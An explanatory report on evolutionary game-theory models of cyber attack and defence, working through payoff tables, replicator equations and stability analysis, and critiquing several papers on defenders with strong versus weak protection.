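# Evolutionary game models of cyber attack and defence when defenders differ in capability

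## What the models describe and the ideas they use

Evolutionary game models of cyber attack and defence represent attackers and defenders as two groups whose members tend to copy whatever has worked well for others in their own group. Researchers use these mathematical models to work out when attacks persist and when strong but expensive protection spreads. In the newest versions, defenders differ in capability, with some running good security tools and others only basic ones.

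A hospital or a small accounting firm can pay for round-the-clock monitoring, specialist staff and fast patching, or it can settle for basic tools that cost very little. Criminals decide whether attacking is worth the trouble based on how many targets have bought the better protection, and whether that protection is worth buying depends in turn on how many criminals are attacking. In *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) say that small and medium-sized firms often cannot afford advanced tools or the people to run them, and cite research in which these firms face nearly half of all cyberattacks worldwide.

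Modellers want to know whether firms that mostly have weak protection today will still have it in the long run or whether strong protection will spread, and how fast. They also want to know whether subsidising defenders or fining attackers would change the long-run outcome or only how soon it is reached.

An evolutionary model usually gives each side two options. Attackers attack or stay away, and defenders choose strong defence (H), which works better and costs more, or weak defence (L). This leaves out nearly all the detail of real attacks and defences. In practice, defenders segment networks, run intrusion detection and plant decoys, and attackers go through reconnaissance, exploitation and lateral movement before they steal any data. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) gives a longer list for both sides.

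### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists call these options strategies. A payoff is what a player gains or loses from one encounter, given both sides' choices. Suppose an attack costs a criminal 1 and a successful one brings in 4. Strong defence costs 7 and stops every attack, while weak defence costs nothing and stops none. A breach costs the small firm 6 and the hospital 20.

| Choices | Criminal's payoff | Small firm's payoff | Hospital's payoff |
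|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, strong defence | −1 | −7 | −7 |
| Attack, weak defence | 3 | −6 | −20 |
| No attack, strong defence | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| No attack, weak defence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small firm does better with weak defence whatever the criminal does, and against weak defence the criminal does better by attacking. "Attack, weak defence" is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. It is also strict, meaning that any player who changes alone does worse. The firm would go from −6 to −7 and the criminal from 3 to 0. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, and here the firm would much prefer the bottom row but cannot get there by itself.

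In the hospital's game, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If criminals attack, the hospital wants strong defence. Strong defence keeps criminals away, but then the 7 spent on it is wasted, and once the hospital stops paying, the criminals come back. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may mix their options in fixed proportions. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* that the proof took up the first six pages of Nash's thesis. In the equilibrium here, 75% of hospitals use strong defence and 35% of criminals attack. With 75% of hospitals strongly defended, an attack on a random hospital earns an average of 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as staying away. With 35% of criminals attacking, weak defence loses an average of 0.35 × 20 = 7, which equals the price of strong defence.

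Both games are asymmetric, since the two sides have different options and payoffs, and hospitals do not imitate criminals. Neither game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain does not always equal the other's loss. When an attack succeeds, the criminal gains 3 and the hospital loses 20, and when it fails, both sides lose. The practical reason, according to *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2025), is that downtime, a damaged reputation and business disruption hurt the victim without enriching the attacker.

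Unlike the evolutionary models in this report, some security models are zero-sum, meaning that whatever hurts the attacker helps the defender by the same amount. *Game Theory Meets Wireless Sensor Networks Security Requirements and Threats Mitigation* (Abdalzaher, Seddik and colleagues, 2016) describes zero-sum models of signal jamming, where the attacker's only aim is to spoil the defender's transmission. The assumption seems reasonable for jamming but fits profit-motivated crime poorly, and *CyGym* (2025), a recent simulation framework, drops it to be more realistic. The choice matters for policy because, without the zero-sum assumption, a measure can hurt attackers badly and barely help defenders.

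### Why the models use copying

In classical game theory, the hospital would calculate the 75% mixture and assume that the criminals had calculated theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that classical theory requires players to have complete and consistent preferences over infinitely many possible gambles, yet experiments repeatedly find people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Evolutionary models assume much less. Each player occasionally looks at another member of its own group and may switch to the other's behaviour if the other is doing better.

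Nash had already seen that an equilibrium could arise without much calculation. His thesis describes what he called the "mass action" interpretation, in which an equilibrium describes a population. According to Kuhn and colleagues, this interpretation appears in none of his other publications. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), a mathematical survey of the field, identifies it with the evolutionary approach that biologists later rediscovered. *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (2016) gives a small worked example in which a population settles on rational-looking behaviour although none of its members needs to reason consciously.

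Evolutionary models also describe change over time. A Nash equilibrium is static, so it doesn't show how a population would reach it, or whether it would. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that for any reasonable process of adjustment, there are some games in which the process never reaches a Nash equilibrium. Someone who wants to know whether strong defence will spread from 10% of firms to 90% therefore has to model how firms change their defences over time.

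Copying also has weaknesses, and it may be poorly suited to security. A behaviour can look successful because of which other players are present at the time. A firm that spent little on protection last year and escaped attack appears to have saved money wisely, while one that spent little and was breached has good reasons to keep quiet. If firms mostly see the lucky ones, they will copy weak defence more than its true payoff warrants. The basic models leave this out because they let players compare average payoffs. Still, a small firm more plausibly copies its neighbours than solves for a mixed equilibrium.

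### What the replicator equation says

The standard equation for this kind of copying is the replicator equation. In words, a behaviour's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If y is the share of defenders with strong defence, then

rate of change of y = y × (payoff of strong defence − average payoff of all defenders).

The attackers have an equation of the same form, and the two are linked, because each side's payoffs depend on the other side's shares.

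In the hospital example, when half the criminals are attacking and 75% of hospitals have strong defence, strong defence has a payoff of −7 and weak defence has a payoff of 0.5 × (−20) = −10. The average over all hospitals is −7.75, so strong defence is 0.75 above average and its share is growing at that moment at a rate of 75% per unit of time. The equation doesn't specify whether that unit is a week or a year. Doubling every payoff doubles the speed and leaves the path unchanged, so the model can't give a speed in calendar time until someone calibrates it with data.

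The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that the replicator equation follows from one imitation rule, in which a player looks at a random member of the group and, if that member earned more, copies their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Other rules give other equations, but under any pure imitation rule, players cannot copy what nobody is doing. If every hospital has weak defence and no criminal attacks, under the replicator equation this never changes, even though the first criminal to attack would make a profit. Modellers get around this by letting a few players experiment, or by adding some defenders who always use strong defence.

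### Equilibria that do not last

A stable state is a mix of behaviours to which the population returns after a small disturbance. Under the replicator equation, every stable state is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are not stable.

Tied payoffs are one reason an equilibrium can fail to be evolutionarily stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which two players earn 2 each if both choose the first option and 1 each otherwise. Everyone choosing the second option is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still earns 1 and so neither gains nor loses. Once two players have switched, they can meet and earn 2 each, and the first option then takes over.

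The hospital game fails in another way. At its equilibrium, 35% of criminals attack and 75% of hospitals are well defended. If a few more criminals attack, strong defence has a higher payoff than weak defence and spreads past 75%. Attacking then becomes unprofitable, and the share of criminals attacking falls well below 35%. Strong defence is no longer worth its cost, so hospitals let their defences slide and attacks rise again. Under the replicator equation, the two shares keep circling the equilibrium without moving steadily towards it or away from it. The equilibrium still gives their averages over each full cycle, though the shares on any given day could be quite different.

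This is a general feature of games between two separate populations. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a state is stable, in the sense of drawing the population back, if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. A strict equilibrium cannot be mixed, because a player who mixes must be indifferent between the options. Szabó and Fáth (2006), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, credit Reinhard Selten with the matching result, from 1980, for the biologists' definition of stability. According to *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024), a mixed equilibrium in a game with two options a side is either a centre, which the population circles as the hospitals do, or a saddle, which attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others.

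Under the replicator equation, the stable outcomes of a simple attack and defence game are those in which everyone on the same side does the same thing. One of these is the small firm's equilibrium, in which every criminal attacks and every firm is weakly defended. If a few firms buy strong defence, they earn less than the other firms and gradually return to weak defence.

### Where the models come from

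Evolutionary game theory began in biology. In 1930, R. A. Fisher used what was essentially a game-theoretic argument to explain why most species have about as many males as females, and in 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price used games to study fights between animals. The replicator equation followed in 1978, and economists and other social scientists then used these tools to model learning and imitation. Inspection games are an older, related type of model from classical game theory. An inspector decides whether to check, the other party decides whether to cheat, and each keeps adjusting to the other, much as the hospitals and criminals do. The game theorist Robert Aumann counted arms control and inspection among the standard political uses of Nash equilibrium. The question of who should pay for security comes from the economics of security, as in a 2019 model of government-subsidised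 security investment by Xinrun Wang, Bo An and Hau Chan.

Evolutionary models of cybersecurity go back at least a decade. In a 2016 survey, Abdalzaher and colleagues recommended them for sensor networks facing intelligent attackers, and in 2018 Deepak Tosh and colleagues modelled how firms decide whether to share information about breaches. Many other models concentrated on catching and punishing attackers. Bashir and colleagues criticised this emphasis in 2025, arguing that defenders can control their own defences but not the attackers. Their own model that year has two very large populations and one level of defence. In May 2026, the same group replaced the choice of whether to defend with a choice between strong and weak defence. They did this to study differential access, which means giving selected defenders earlier, wider or cheaper use of powerful AI security tools. Any ordinary defender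 in that model can choose either option, so a "weak defender" is one who has chosen the cheap tools. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, July 2026) puts the players on a grid where each deals only with four neighbours, and lets every player both attack and defend.

### Notation

The table gives the main symbols, with baseline values from the May 2026 paper by Bashir and colleagues. The values have no units, and only their relative sizes matter. A subscript marks the grade of defence where needed, as in p_H and p_L.

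| Symbol | Meaning | Strong defence (H) | Weak defence (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Effectiveness: the probability that a defence stops an attack | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| c_d | Cost of defending | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| b_d | Benefit of defending | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| w | Loss from a breach | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| c_a | Cost of attacking | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| b_a | Benefit of a successful attack | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| x | Share of attackers who attack | | |
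| y | Share of defenders with strong defence | | |
| β | Selection intensity: how strongly payoff differences decide whom players copy | | |
| z | Number of committed defenders, who always use strong defence and never copy others | | |

The papers use different notation. The 2025 paper uses v for effectiveness and α and β for the shares of active attackers and active defenders, so its β does not denote selection intensity.

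An attack's average payoff is b_a(1 − p) − c_a. With the values in the table, this is about −0.51 against strong defence and 0.30 against weak defence. Most of the difference comes from the cost of attacking, which is more than eight times as high against a strong defender, because the two defences stop attacks at similar rates.

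## Writing the basic attack and defence game and finding its stable states

In the simplest version of the game, which Bashir and colleagues used in their 2025 model, an organisation either defends itself or does not. There is only one grade of defence, with effectiveness p, and y is the share of organisations that have it. As before, x is the share of attackers who attack. The full model also includes fines for attackers who get caught, but the 2025 analysis starts with the fines at zero because the police seldom catch anyone.

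### What each side earns

The example below uses w = 1, p = 0.6, c_d = 0.2, b_d = 0.5, b_a = 0.8 and c_a = 0.4.

| Choices | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | b_a − c_a = 0.4 | −w = −1 |
| No attack, defence | 0 | b_d − c_d = 0.3 |
| Attack, defence | b_a(1 − p) − c_a = −0.08 | p·b_d − (1 − p)w − c_d = −0.3 |

An attacker who stays away earns nothing, while one who attacks spends c_a each time and gains b_a if the attack succeeds. Attacks always succeed against undefended organisations but succeed with probability 1 − p against defended ones, so the average gain from attacking a defended organisation is b_a(1 − p) before subtracting c_a.

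An organisation without defence loses w if it is attacked. An organisation with defence pays c_d whether or not an attack comes. If it is attacked, the defence holds with probability p and it gains b_d, or the defence fails with probability 1 − p and it loses w. If no attack comes, it gains the full b_d.

The defender's payoff of zero in the top row is odd. Bashir and colleagues define b_d as the defender's benefit for not being breached, but an undefended organisation that nobody attacks gets nothing, even though it has not been breached either. Their May 2026 and July 2026 papers both have this zero, and the long-run forecast depends on it.

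The 2025 model also limits the six quantities. The loss w lies between 0 and 1, and both costs are smaller than w. Attacking an undefended organisation is always profitable, because c_a is below b_a. Defence always costs less than its benefit, because c_d is below b_d. The benefit b_d is at most w.

### Four comparisons

Players who copy successful strategies respond only to the difference in payoff between their own two options. If every attacked organisation received an extra 10, whether or not it had defended itself, nobody would have a new reason to switch. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the general rule that adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs against a given choice by the other leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. The eight payoffs in the matrix therefore reduce to four comparisons.

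| Behaviour | It pays if | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking an undefended organisation | b_a > c_a | 0.8 > 0.4, so it pays |
| Attacking a defended organisation | b_a(1 − p) > c_a | 0.32 < 0.4, so it does not |
| Defending when nobody attacks | b_d > c_d | 0.5 > 0.2, so it pays |
| Defending when everybody attacks | p(b_d + w) > c_d | 0.9 > 0.2, so it pays |

Only the bottom row needs algebra. Under attack, defending is better than not defending if p·b_d − (1 − p)w − c_d > −w, which simplifies to p(b_d + w) > c_d, where c_d is the cost of defence. Defence has a probability p of turning a breach into a failed attack, and each time it does, the organisation avoids losing w and also gains b_d.

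Rearranging the comparison for a defended target gives the effectiveness above which a defence makes attacking that target unprofitable. Bashir and colleagues wrote this condition in July 2026 as p > 1 − c_a/b_a. The threshold in the example is 50%, so a defence that stops 60% of attacks makes attacking its owner unprofitable, but it does not protect organisations that have no defence.

In May 2026, Bashir and colleagues called all four comparisons risk dominance. *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives the usual definition, in which one option risk-dominates another if it earns more against an opponent who picks each available option equally often. The four comparisons instead hold the other side's behaviour fixed, so the label does not have its usual meaning here.

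The game has four states in which everyone on the same side behaves alike. Such a state is stable when each side would do worse by switching alone, which makes it a strict Nash equilibrium.

| State | Attackers keep to it if | Defenders keep to it if |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks, nobody defends | c_a > b_a | c_d > b_d |
| Everybody attacks, nobody defends | b_a > c_a | c_d > p(b_d + w) |
| Nobody attacks, everybody defends | c_a > b_a(1 − p) | b_d > c_d |
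| Everybody attacks, everybody defends | b_a(1 − p) > c_a | p(b_d + w) > c_d |

In the example, only universal defence without attacks meets both of its conditions.

The 2025 preprint by Bashir and colleagues misprints the attackers' condition for universal defence without attacks as c_a > b_a(1 + v), where v is their symbol for effectiveness. An attack would then have to cost more than its full prize, which the model's limits forbid, so the state could never be stable. The correct factor is 1 − v, which follows from the preprint's eigenvalues and appears in the May 2026 paper. The error seems to be confined to the text, since this state is very often stable in the preprint's simulations.

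The limits also rule out the state in which nobody attacks and nobody defends, because they make both attacking and defending profitable there. That state therefore could not have appeared in Bashir and colleagues' simulations, although they take its absence as a sign that running an unsecured system is unwise.

### How the shares move

The replicator equation turns the comparisons into movement. With two options, an option's lead over the population average equals its lead over the other option, multiplied by the share of players using the other option. The two equations are therefore

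dx/dt = x(1 − x) × [b_a(1 − p·y) − c_a]

dy/dt = y(1 − y) × [b_d − c_d + x(p·w − (1 − p)b_d)]

The bracket in the attackers' equation is the average profit from attacking a random organisation, which in the example is 0.4 − 0.48y. Attacks become more common while fewer than 83% of organisations defend themselves. Above that share, called the deterrence threshold, attacking a random target loses money on average, so attacks become less common.

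The bracketed term in the defenders' equation is the average gain from having defence, which here is 0.3 + 0.4x. It is positive whatever the attackers do, so defence spreads from any starting point.

If half the attackers are attacking and 10% of organisations defend themselves at the start, the share of attackers who attack peaks at 78% after about 6.6 time units, when defence passes the threshold. Attacks then die out slowly, because an attack on a defended organisation loses only 0.08 on average, and the share does not fall below 10% until about time 52. An early observer would see defence and attacks growing together and might well conclude that defence was not working.

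### Testing stability with the Jacobian

The standard test of stability uses the Jacobian, a two-by-two matrix of partial derivatives that shows how a small increase in either share affects the rate at which each share changes.

| | Slightly more attack | Slightly more defence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of attack | (1 − 2x)[b_a(1 − p·y) − c_a] | −x(1 − x)p·b_a |
| Speed of defence | y(1 − y)[p·w − (1 − p)b_d] | (1 − 2y)[b_d − c_d + x(p·w − (1 − p)b_d)] |

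The table has two eigenvalues, which are the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink. The state is stable if both are negative, because every small disturbance then dies away, but if either is positive, some disturbances grow.

When everyone on each side behaves alike, x and y are each either 0 or 1, so the top-right and bottom-left entries are zero and the eigenvalues are the two diagonal entries. In the example, when every organisation defends and nobody attacks, the eigenvalues are −0.08 and −0.3. A small group of attackers would therefore shrink at a rate of 8% per unit of time, and a small group of undefended organisations at 30%.

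Every other uniform state has at least one positive eigenvalue. If everybody attacks and nobody defends, the eigenvalues are −0.4 and 0.7, and defence invades at a rate of 0.7. If everybody attacks and everybody defends, the eigenvalues are 0.08 and −0.7, and attackers gradually give up. If nobody attacks and nobody defends, the eigenvalues are 0.4 and 0.3, so both behaviours spread once a few players try them. These eigenvalues are the margins from the four comparisons with a sign attached, so the comparisons are enough to find the stable uniform states without a Jacobian.

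### Who receives the benefit of not being breached

In the example, an organisation earns 0.3 more with defence than without it even when there are no active attackers, so all organisations would still end up buying defence in that case. This follows from the zero in the top row of the matrix and the rule that b_d exceeds c_d.

Giving an undefended firm a payoff of zero when nobody attacks makes sense if b_d stands for advantages that only defended firms get, whether or not they are attacked. For example, a firm with certified security may win contracts that other firms can't bid for, or pay less for insurance. But if b_d stands for a normal year's trading without an interruption, an undefended firm that nobody attacks gets the same benefit and also saves the cost of defence.

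Paying b_d to every unbreached organisation changes one entry in the matrix. With no attack and no defence, the defender now gets 0.5 instead of 0. Defending when nobody attacks then wastes 0.2, and the defenders' equation becomes

dy/dt = y(1 − y) × [x·p(w + b_d) − c_d]

The attackers' equation stays the same. In the example, the new bracket is 0.9x − 0.2, so defence spreads only while more than 22% of attackers are attacking.

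None of the four uniform states is stable any more, and the population follows the same kind of cycle as the hospitals and criminals.

Setting the two brackets to zero gives the mixed equilibrium:

attack share x = c_d / (p(w + b_d)) = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 22%

defence share y = (b_a − c_a) / (p·b_a) = 0.4 / 0.48 ≈ 83%

With perfect defence and no separate benefit, the same formulas give the hospital game's 35% and 75%.

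A cycle occurs only if attacking an undefended organisation is profitable, attacking a defended one is not, and defence is worth its cost under attack. These conditions are close to those in *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), which studies an inspector who pays a cost c to inspect and catches a violator with probability λ. A violator gains l by escaping and pays a fine f if caught. In equilibrium, the share of people who break the rules is c/(λ(l + f)), the cost of inspection divided by what it can be expected to recover. The attack share has the same form, with defence in place of inspection.

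Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, work out the motion for a similar inspection game. All four uniform states are saddles, and the population moves around the mixed equilibrium in closed loops. They find a quantity that stays constant along each loop, so the starting point fixes the loop for good. For the attack game with the example numbers, the corresponding quantity is

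y^0.4 × (1 − y)^0.08 × x^0.2 × (1 − x)^0.7

The exponents are the margins in the four comparisons. If half the attackers attack and half the organisations defend at the start, the attack share swings between about 3% and 60%, and the defence share between about 33% and more than 99%. Over a full loop, the attack share averages 22% and the defence share 83%. If the shares start close to those averages, they make small loops around them, each taking about 62 time units.

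Changing one entry in the matrix changes the forecast from no attacks to attacks that recur indefinitely. It also leaves defenders worse off. They settle at 0.3 each in the published game but average about 0.17 in the cyclic game, even though the cyclic game gives undefended organisations an extra 0.5 when they are not attacked. That extra payoff leads others to drop their defences, which brings the attackers back.

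The two games also respond differently to policy. Suppose the cost of attacking rises from 0.4 to 0.6. In the published game, the last attackers disappear at 28% per unit of time instead of 8%. In the cyclic game, the average attack share stays at 22%, but the average defence share falls from 83% to 42%. When attacking costs more, less defence is enough to deter attackers, so organisations spend less on defence until attacks are as common as before. A fine on attackers would have much the same effect.

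Kolokoltsov and colleagues trace this result to George Tsebelis, who argued that a larger penalty changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often crime occurs at equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari call this the central paradox of law enforcement and show that it weakens in small populations, where chance eventually ends the cycle.

A modeller can give an undefended organisation that nobody attacks any payoff u from zero to the full benefit b_d. Defending when nobody attacks is then worthwhile only if b_d − u is greater than c_d. In the example, this holds until u reaches 0.3, or 60% of the full benefit. When u is below 0.3, defence takes over and attacks die out. At higher values the population cycles, and the average attack share rises from zero to 12.5% when u is 0.4 and 22% when u is 0.5.

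We could therefore test which matrix fits by measuring how much more a defended firm earns than a similar undefended firm in a year when neither is attacked, and whether the difference covers the cost of the defence. It may do so for a supplier whose customers insist on certification. A restaurant's customers are unlikely to know what security software it runs, so the cyclic game seems to describe restaurants better. The cyclic game also fits the more natural reading of "benefit for not being breached".

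### Why the population never settles on a mixture

A population can keep circling a point where nobody has any reason to change. In many games played within one population, though, the mix of strategies corrects itself. If too many animals become aggressive, they meet each other more often and get hurt, so aggression becomes less common again.

Attackers and defenders have no such mechanism, because a defender's payoff depends on what attackers do and not on what other defenders do. At the mixed equilibrium, defending and not defending earn the same. This remains true if a few more organisations drop their defences, so defenders have no incentive to return to the equilibrium. Defending becomes the better option only after attackers respond by attacking more. By the time defenders react, the attack share has also moved away from equilibrium, so the defenders overshoot.

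A mixed equilibrium is never strict, so it fails the usual definitions of evolutionary stability for two populations. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, sort these definitions into families. In one family, newcomers with a different behaviour must have lower payoffs than the existing players in each population separately, while in another their payoffs must be lower when added across the two populations.

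Theorists have proposed looser definitions of stability so that mixtures can qualify. One is what Hofbauer and Sigmund call a Nash–Pareto pair, in which newcomers in the two populations cannot both gain at the same time. The equilibrium of the cyclic game meets this definition, because the additional attackers lose if attacks and defence both rise, and the organisations that dropped their defences lose if attacks rise while defence falls. The two populations still circle the equilibrium, though, so meeting the definition doesn't mean that they will return to it.

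The Jacobian shows the same thing. At any mixed equilibrium, both square brackets in the replicator equations are zero, so both diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero. Its eigenvalues are then plus and minus the square root of the product of the other two entries, so they can't both be negative.

- If that product is negative, the eigenvalues are imaginary and the population circles. This happens in the cyclic game, where more defence reduces attacks and more attacks increase defence. The example has eigenvalues of about ±0.10i.
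- If the product is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative. The equilibrium is then a saddle, and nearly every disturbance eventually carries the population away from it.

Bashir and colleagues describe the mixed point in their 2025 model as a potential stable equilibrium. They omit an analytical stability condition because the eigenvalues look complicated, and use numerical simulations instead. The mixed point in their example has eigenvalues of 0.0415 and −0.0415, so it is a saddle. Without fines, the square-root formula shows that every mixed point in their model is a saddle. More defence always makes attacking less profitable, so the top-right entry of the Jacobian is negative. Within the model's limits, a mixed equilibrium exists only if defence is worthwhile when nobody attacks but not when everybody does. The bottom-left entry is therefore also negative, and the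 product of the two entries is positive.

A weak but fashionable defence would fit this description. Suppose it stops 20% of attacks, costs 0.4, brings a benefit of 0.6 and protects something worth 1. An organisation gains 0.2 from it when there are no attacks. Under constant attack, the expected saving is 0.2 × (0.6 + 1) = 0.32, which is less than the cost. If an attack costs 0.7 and earns 0.8 when it succeeds, attackers gain 0.1 from an undefended target and lose 0.06 on average against a defended one.

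This population has two stable states: full defence with no attacks, and full attack with no defence. A saddle lies between them, with 71% attacking and 63% defending. Its eigenvalues are about ±0.046, close to those in the 2025 example. If attacks rise a little from there and defence falls a little, attackers find more open targets and organisations find their weak defence less worthwhile, so both changes speed up. A small shift the other way leads to full defence and no attacks, so a temporary push could have a permanent effect.

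Few real defences seem to lose their value when attackers become active. Such defences appear in the model because a defended organisation receives b_d in full when left alone and mostly loses it under attack. If every unbreached organisation receives b_d instead, attacks can only make defence more attractive, and the saddle and the second stable state both disappear.

### What 100,000 random games add

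Nobody knows the true values of the six quantities, so Bashir and colleagues drew 100,000 random sets of values within their limits and counted the stable states in each game. They found one stable state in 98.4% of games and two in the other 1.6%. The most common stable state, in which all defenders defend and all attackers attack, occurred in 39.8% of games. Universal defence without attacks was second, and universal attack without defence was third.

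The article appeared in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2026. In its abstract, Bashir and colleagues repeat the figures of 100,000 and 39.8%, and add that in over 80% of games the population converges to a stable state at the boundary, where at least one side behaves uniformly. The four comparisons imply the stronger result that, apart from exact ties, every game within the limits has at least one stable uniform state.

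If attacking a defended organisation is unprofitable, universal defence without attacks is stable, because the limits guarantee that defending is profitable when nobody attacks. If it is profitable, attackers attack regardless of what defenders do, and defenders settle on whichever option is better under attack. Two stable states occur only when attacking a defended organisation and defending under attack are both unprofitable, as with the weak defence above. The 98.4% and 1.6% in the preprint add up to 100%, as they should.

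The simulations therefore could not have produced a cycle. If b_d went to every unbreached organisation, the games in which attacking a defended organisation is worthwhile would reach the same outcome as they do now. The games whose only stable state is universal defence without attacks would have no stable state and would cycle. Going by the preprint's percentages and ranking, these make up roughly a third of the sample. The remaining 1.6%, which now have two stable states, would keep only the one in which everybody attacks and nobody defends.

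The 39.8% figure is the share of the sampled range that satisfies two inequalities, not the probability of endless attack and defence in the real world. Drawing all six quantities evenly between 0 and 1, and discarding the sets that break the limits, would instead make universal defence without attacks the most common outcome, at about 47% against 36% for endless attack and defence.

In the preprint, universal attack without defence is most common when the effectiveness of defence, p, is about 0.1, and rare once p passes 0.5. Since w is at least as large as b_d, p(b_d + w) is at least 2p·b_d. Once p reaches 0.5, this is at least b_d, which is always more than c_d, so defending is better than not defending even under constant attack. Within the model's limits, a defence that stops at least half of all attacks will therefore always spread to everyone.

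The attackers' behaviour depends on how far effectiveness exceeds that. Everybody attacking while everybody defends is most often stable when p is near 0.5, where defence is good enough to be worth its cost but often not good enough to deter attackers. As p rises further, universal defence without attacks becomes more common. Bashir and colleagues report that it peaks at around 0.9, and they attribute the drop after that to the very high cost of perfect defence. However, their limits don't link cost to effectiveness, and attackers' profits from defended targets can only shrink as p rises. Universal defence without attacks should therefore keep becoming more common up to p = 1, so the drop probably comes from the sampling or from how they grouped the games.

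The journal abstract by Bashir and colleagues also reports that raising effectiveness from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the frequency of successful attacks by nearly 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the model. In the model, at least four fifths of attacks succeed at 0.2, but only a fifth succeed at 0.8, where every organisation ends up with defence. Successful attacks would therefore fall by at least 75% even if just as many attackers carried on. The 50% may instead refer to percentage points, or to how often attackers attack.

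## Giving defenders different effectiveness and cost

A modeller who wants some defenders to be better protected than others first has to decide whether the weaker defenders can copy the stronger ones. A small clinic can sign up for the same monitoring service as a nearby hospital, but it can't copy the hospital's budget or security staff. Strong defence can spread to every organisation if capability is a choice, but only to those that can pay for it and run it if capability is fixed.

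*Asymmetric evolutionary games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) distinguishes a player's behaviour from its baseline trait in evolutionary games generally. The trait, such as being strong or weak, can change what a behaviour costs or achieves. Offspring may inherit both from a parent, but a player who imitates another copies only the behaviour and keeps its own trait. A model of imitation therefore has to track the two separately. This applies to firms, which mostly learn from each other by imitation.

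Bashir and colleagues treat capability as a choice in their May 2026 model. They write that defenders choose between strong and weak defence according to their resources, but those resources don't appear in any of the payoffs. Strong defence costs every ordinary defender the same. They leave modelling defenders with different resources to future work.

### Payoffs with strong and weak defence

The game has the same structure as the basic one, except that weak defence replaces no defence. At the baseline values, weak defence still stops three in four attacks.

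| | Strong defence (H) | Weak defence (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker who attacks | b_aH(1 − p_H) − c_aH = −0.508 | b_aL(1 − p_L) − c_aL = 0.300 |
| Attacker who stays away | 0 | 0 |
| Defender under attack | p_H·b_dH − (1 − p_H)w_H − c_dH = 0.165 | p_L·b_dL − (1 − p_L)w_L − c_dL = 0.188 |
| Defender not under attack | b_dH − c_dH = 0.34 | b_dL − c_dL = 0.35 |

For example, a strong defender under attack has an 82% chance of getting its benefit of 0.75 and an 18% chance of losing 0.22, with a cost of 0.41 either way. Its average payoff is 0.82 × 0.75 − 0.18 × 0.22 − 0.41 = 0.165.

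Bashir and colleagues assume that strong defence stops more attacks, costs more and brings a larger benefit. When they test their findings in 10,000 random games, they also assume that a breach costs a strong defender more, that attacking a strong defender costs the attacker more, and that such an attack earns more if it succeeds. The baseline values satisfy all six assumptions. The paper's payoff equations show the same attack cost and reward for both grades of defence, but its stability conditions and baseline values have separate ones for each grade.

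A weak defender that nobody attacks gets a benefit, unlike an undefended organisation in the basic game, but that benefit is 0.20 smaller than a strong defender's.

### Why weak defence takes over

Weak defence earns 0.010 more than strong defence when nobody attacks and 0.022 more when everybody does, so strong defence becomes less common from any starting point. Attackers profit from weak targets, so the population ends up in its only stable state, with every attacker attacking and every defender weakly protected. Bashir and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and found the same trend, which strengthened as selection intensity rose.

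Attackers in the model pick targets at random and can't see how well defended a target is. If a share y of defenders has strong defence, an attack earns on average

0.300 × (1 − y) − 0.508 × y = 0.300 − 0.808y

This is zero at the deterrence threshold, where y is 0.300/0.808, or about 37%. In general, the threshold is the profit from attacking a weak defender, divided by the sum of that profit and the loss from attacking a strong one. Once more than 37% of defenders have strong defence, attacks die out, and the other defenders are safe without paying for strong defence.

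The threshold depends heavily on the separate attack costs. If attacking either kind of defender cost 0.10 and a successful attack earned 1.60, attacking a strong defender would make a profit of 0.188, so attacks would continue even if every defender were strong. If the cost were 0.85 and the reward 1.90 for both, attacking a weak defender would lose 0.375, so no one would attack even if every defender were weak. With the same cost and reward for both, a threshold exists only if the cost is between 18% and 25% of the reward. In the baseline, deterrence therefore comes mainly from the much higher cost of attacking a strong defender. Bashir and colleagues do not explain why that cost is so much higher.

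If all defenders had strong defence and nobody attacked, each would earn 0.34, compared with 0.188 in the stable state. But each could then earn 0.35 by switching to weak defence, since one defender's switch would not bring the attackers back. If enough defenders switched, the attackers would return.

If 90% of defenders start with strong defence and almost nobody attacks, strong defence declines slowly. Switching away from it gains a defender only 0.01, so its share takes about 270 time units to fall to 37%. Attacks can then grow by up to 30% per unit of time. Anyone watching only the number of attacks would notice no problem until most of the defenders who started with strong defence had dropped it.

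### Why attacks make strong defence less attractive

One would expect firms to want better protection when more criminals are active. In the baseline the reverse is true. The payoff of strong defence minus the payoff of weak defence is

−0.010 − 0.012x

where x is the share of attackers who attack. The gap is negative from the start and widens as attacks increase.

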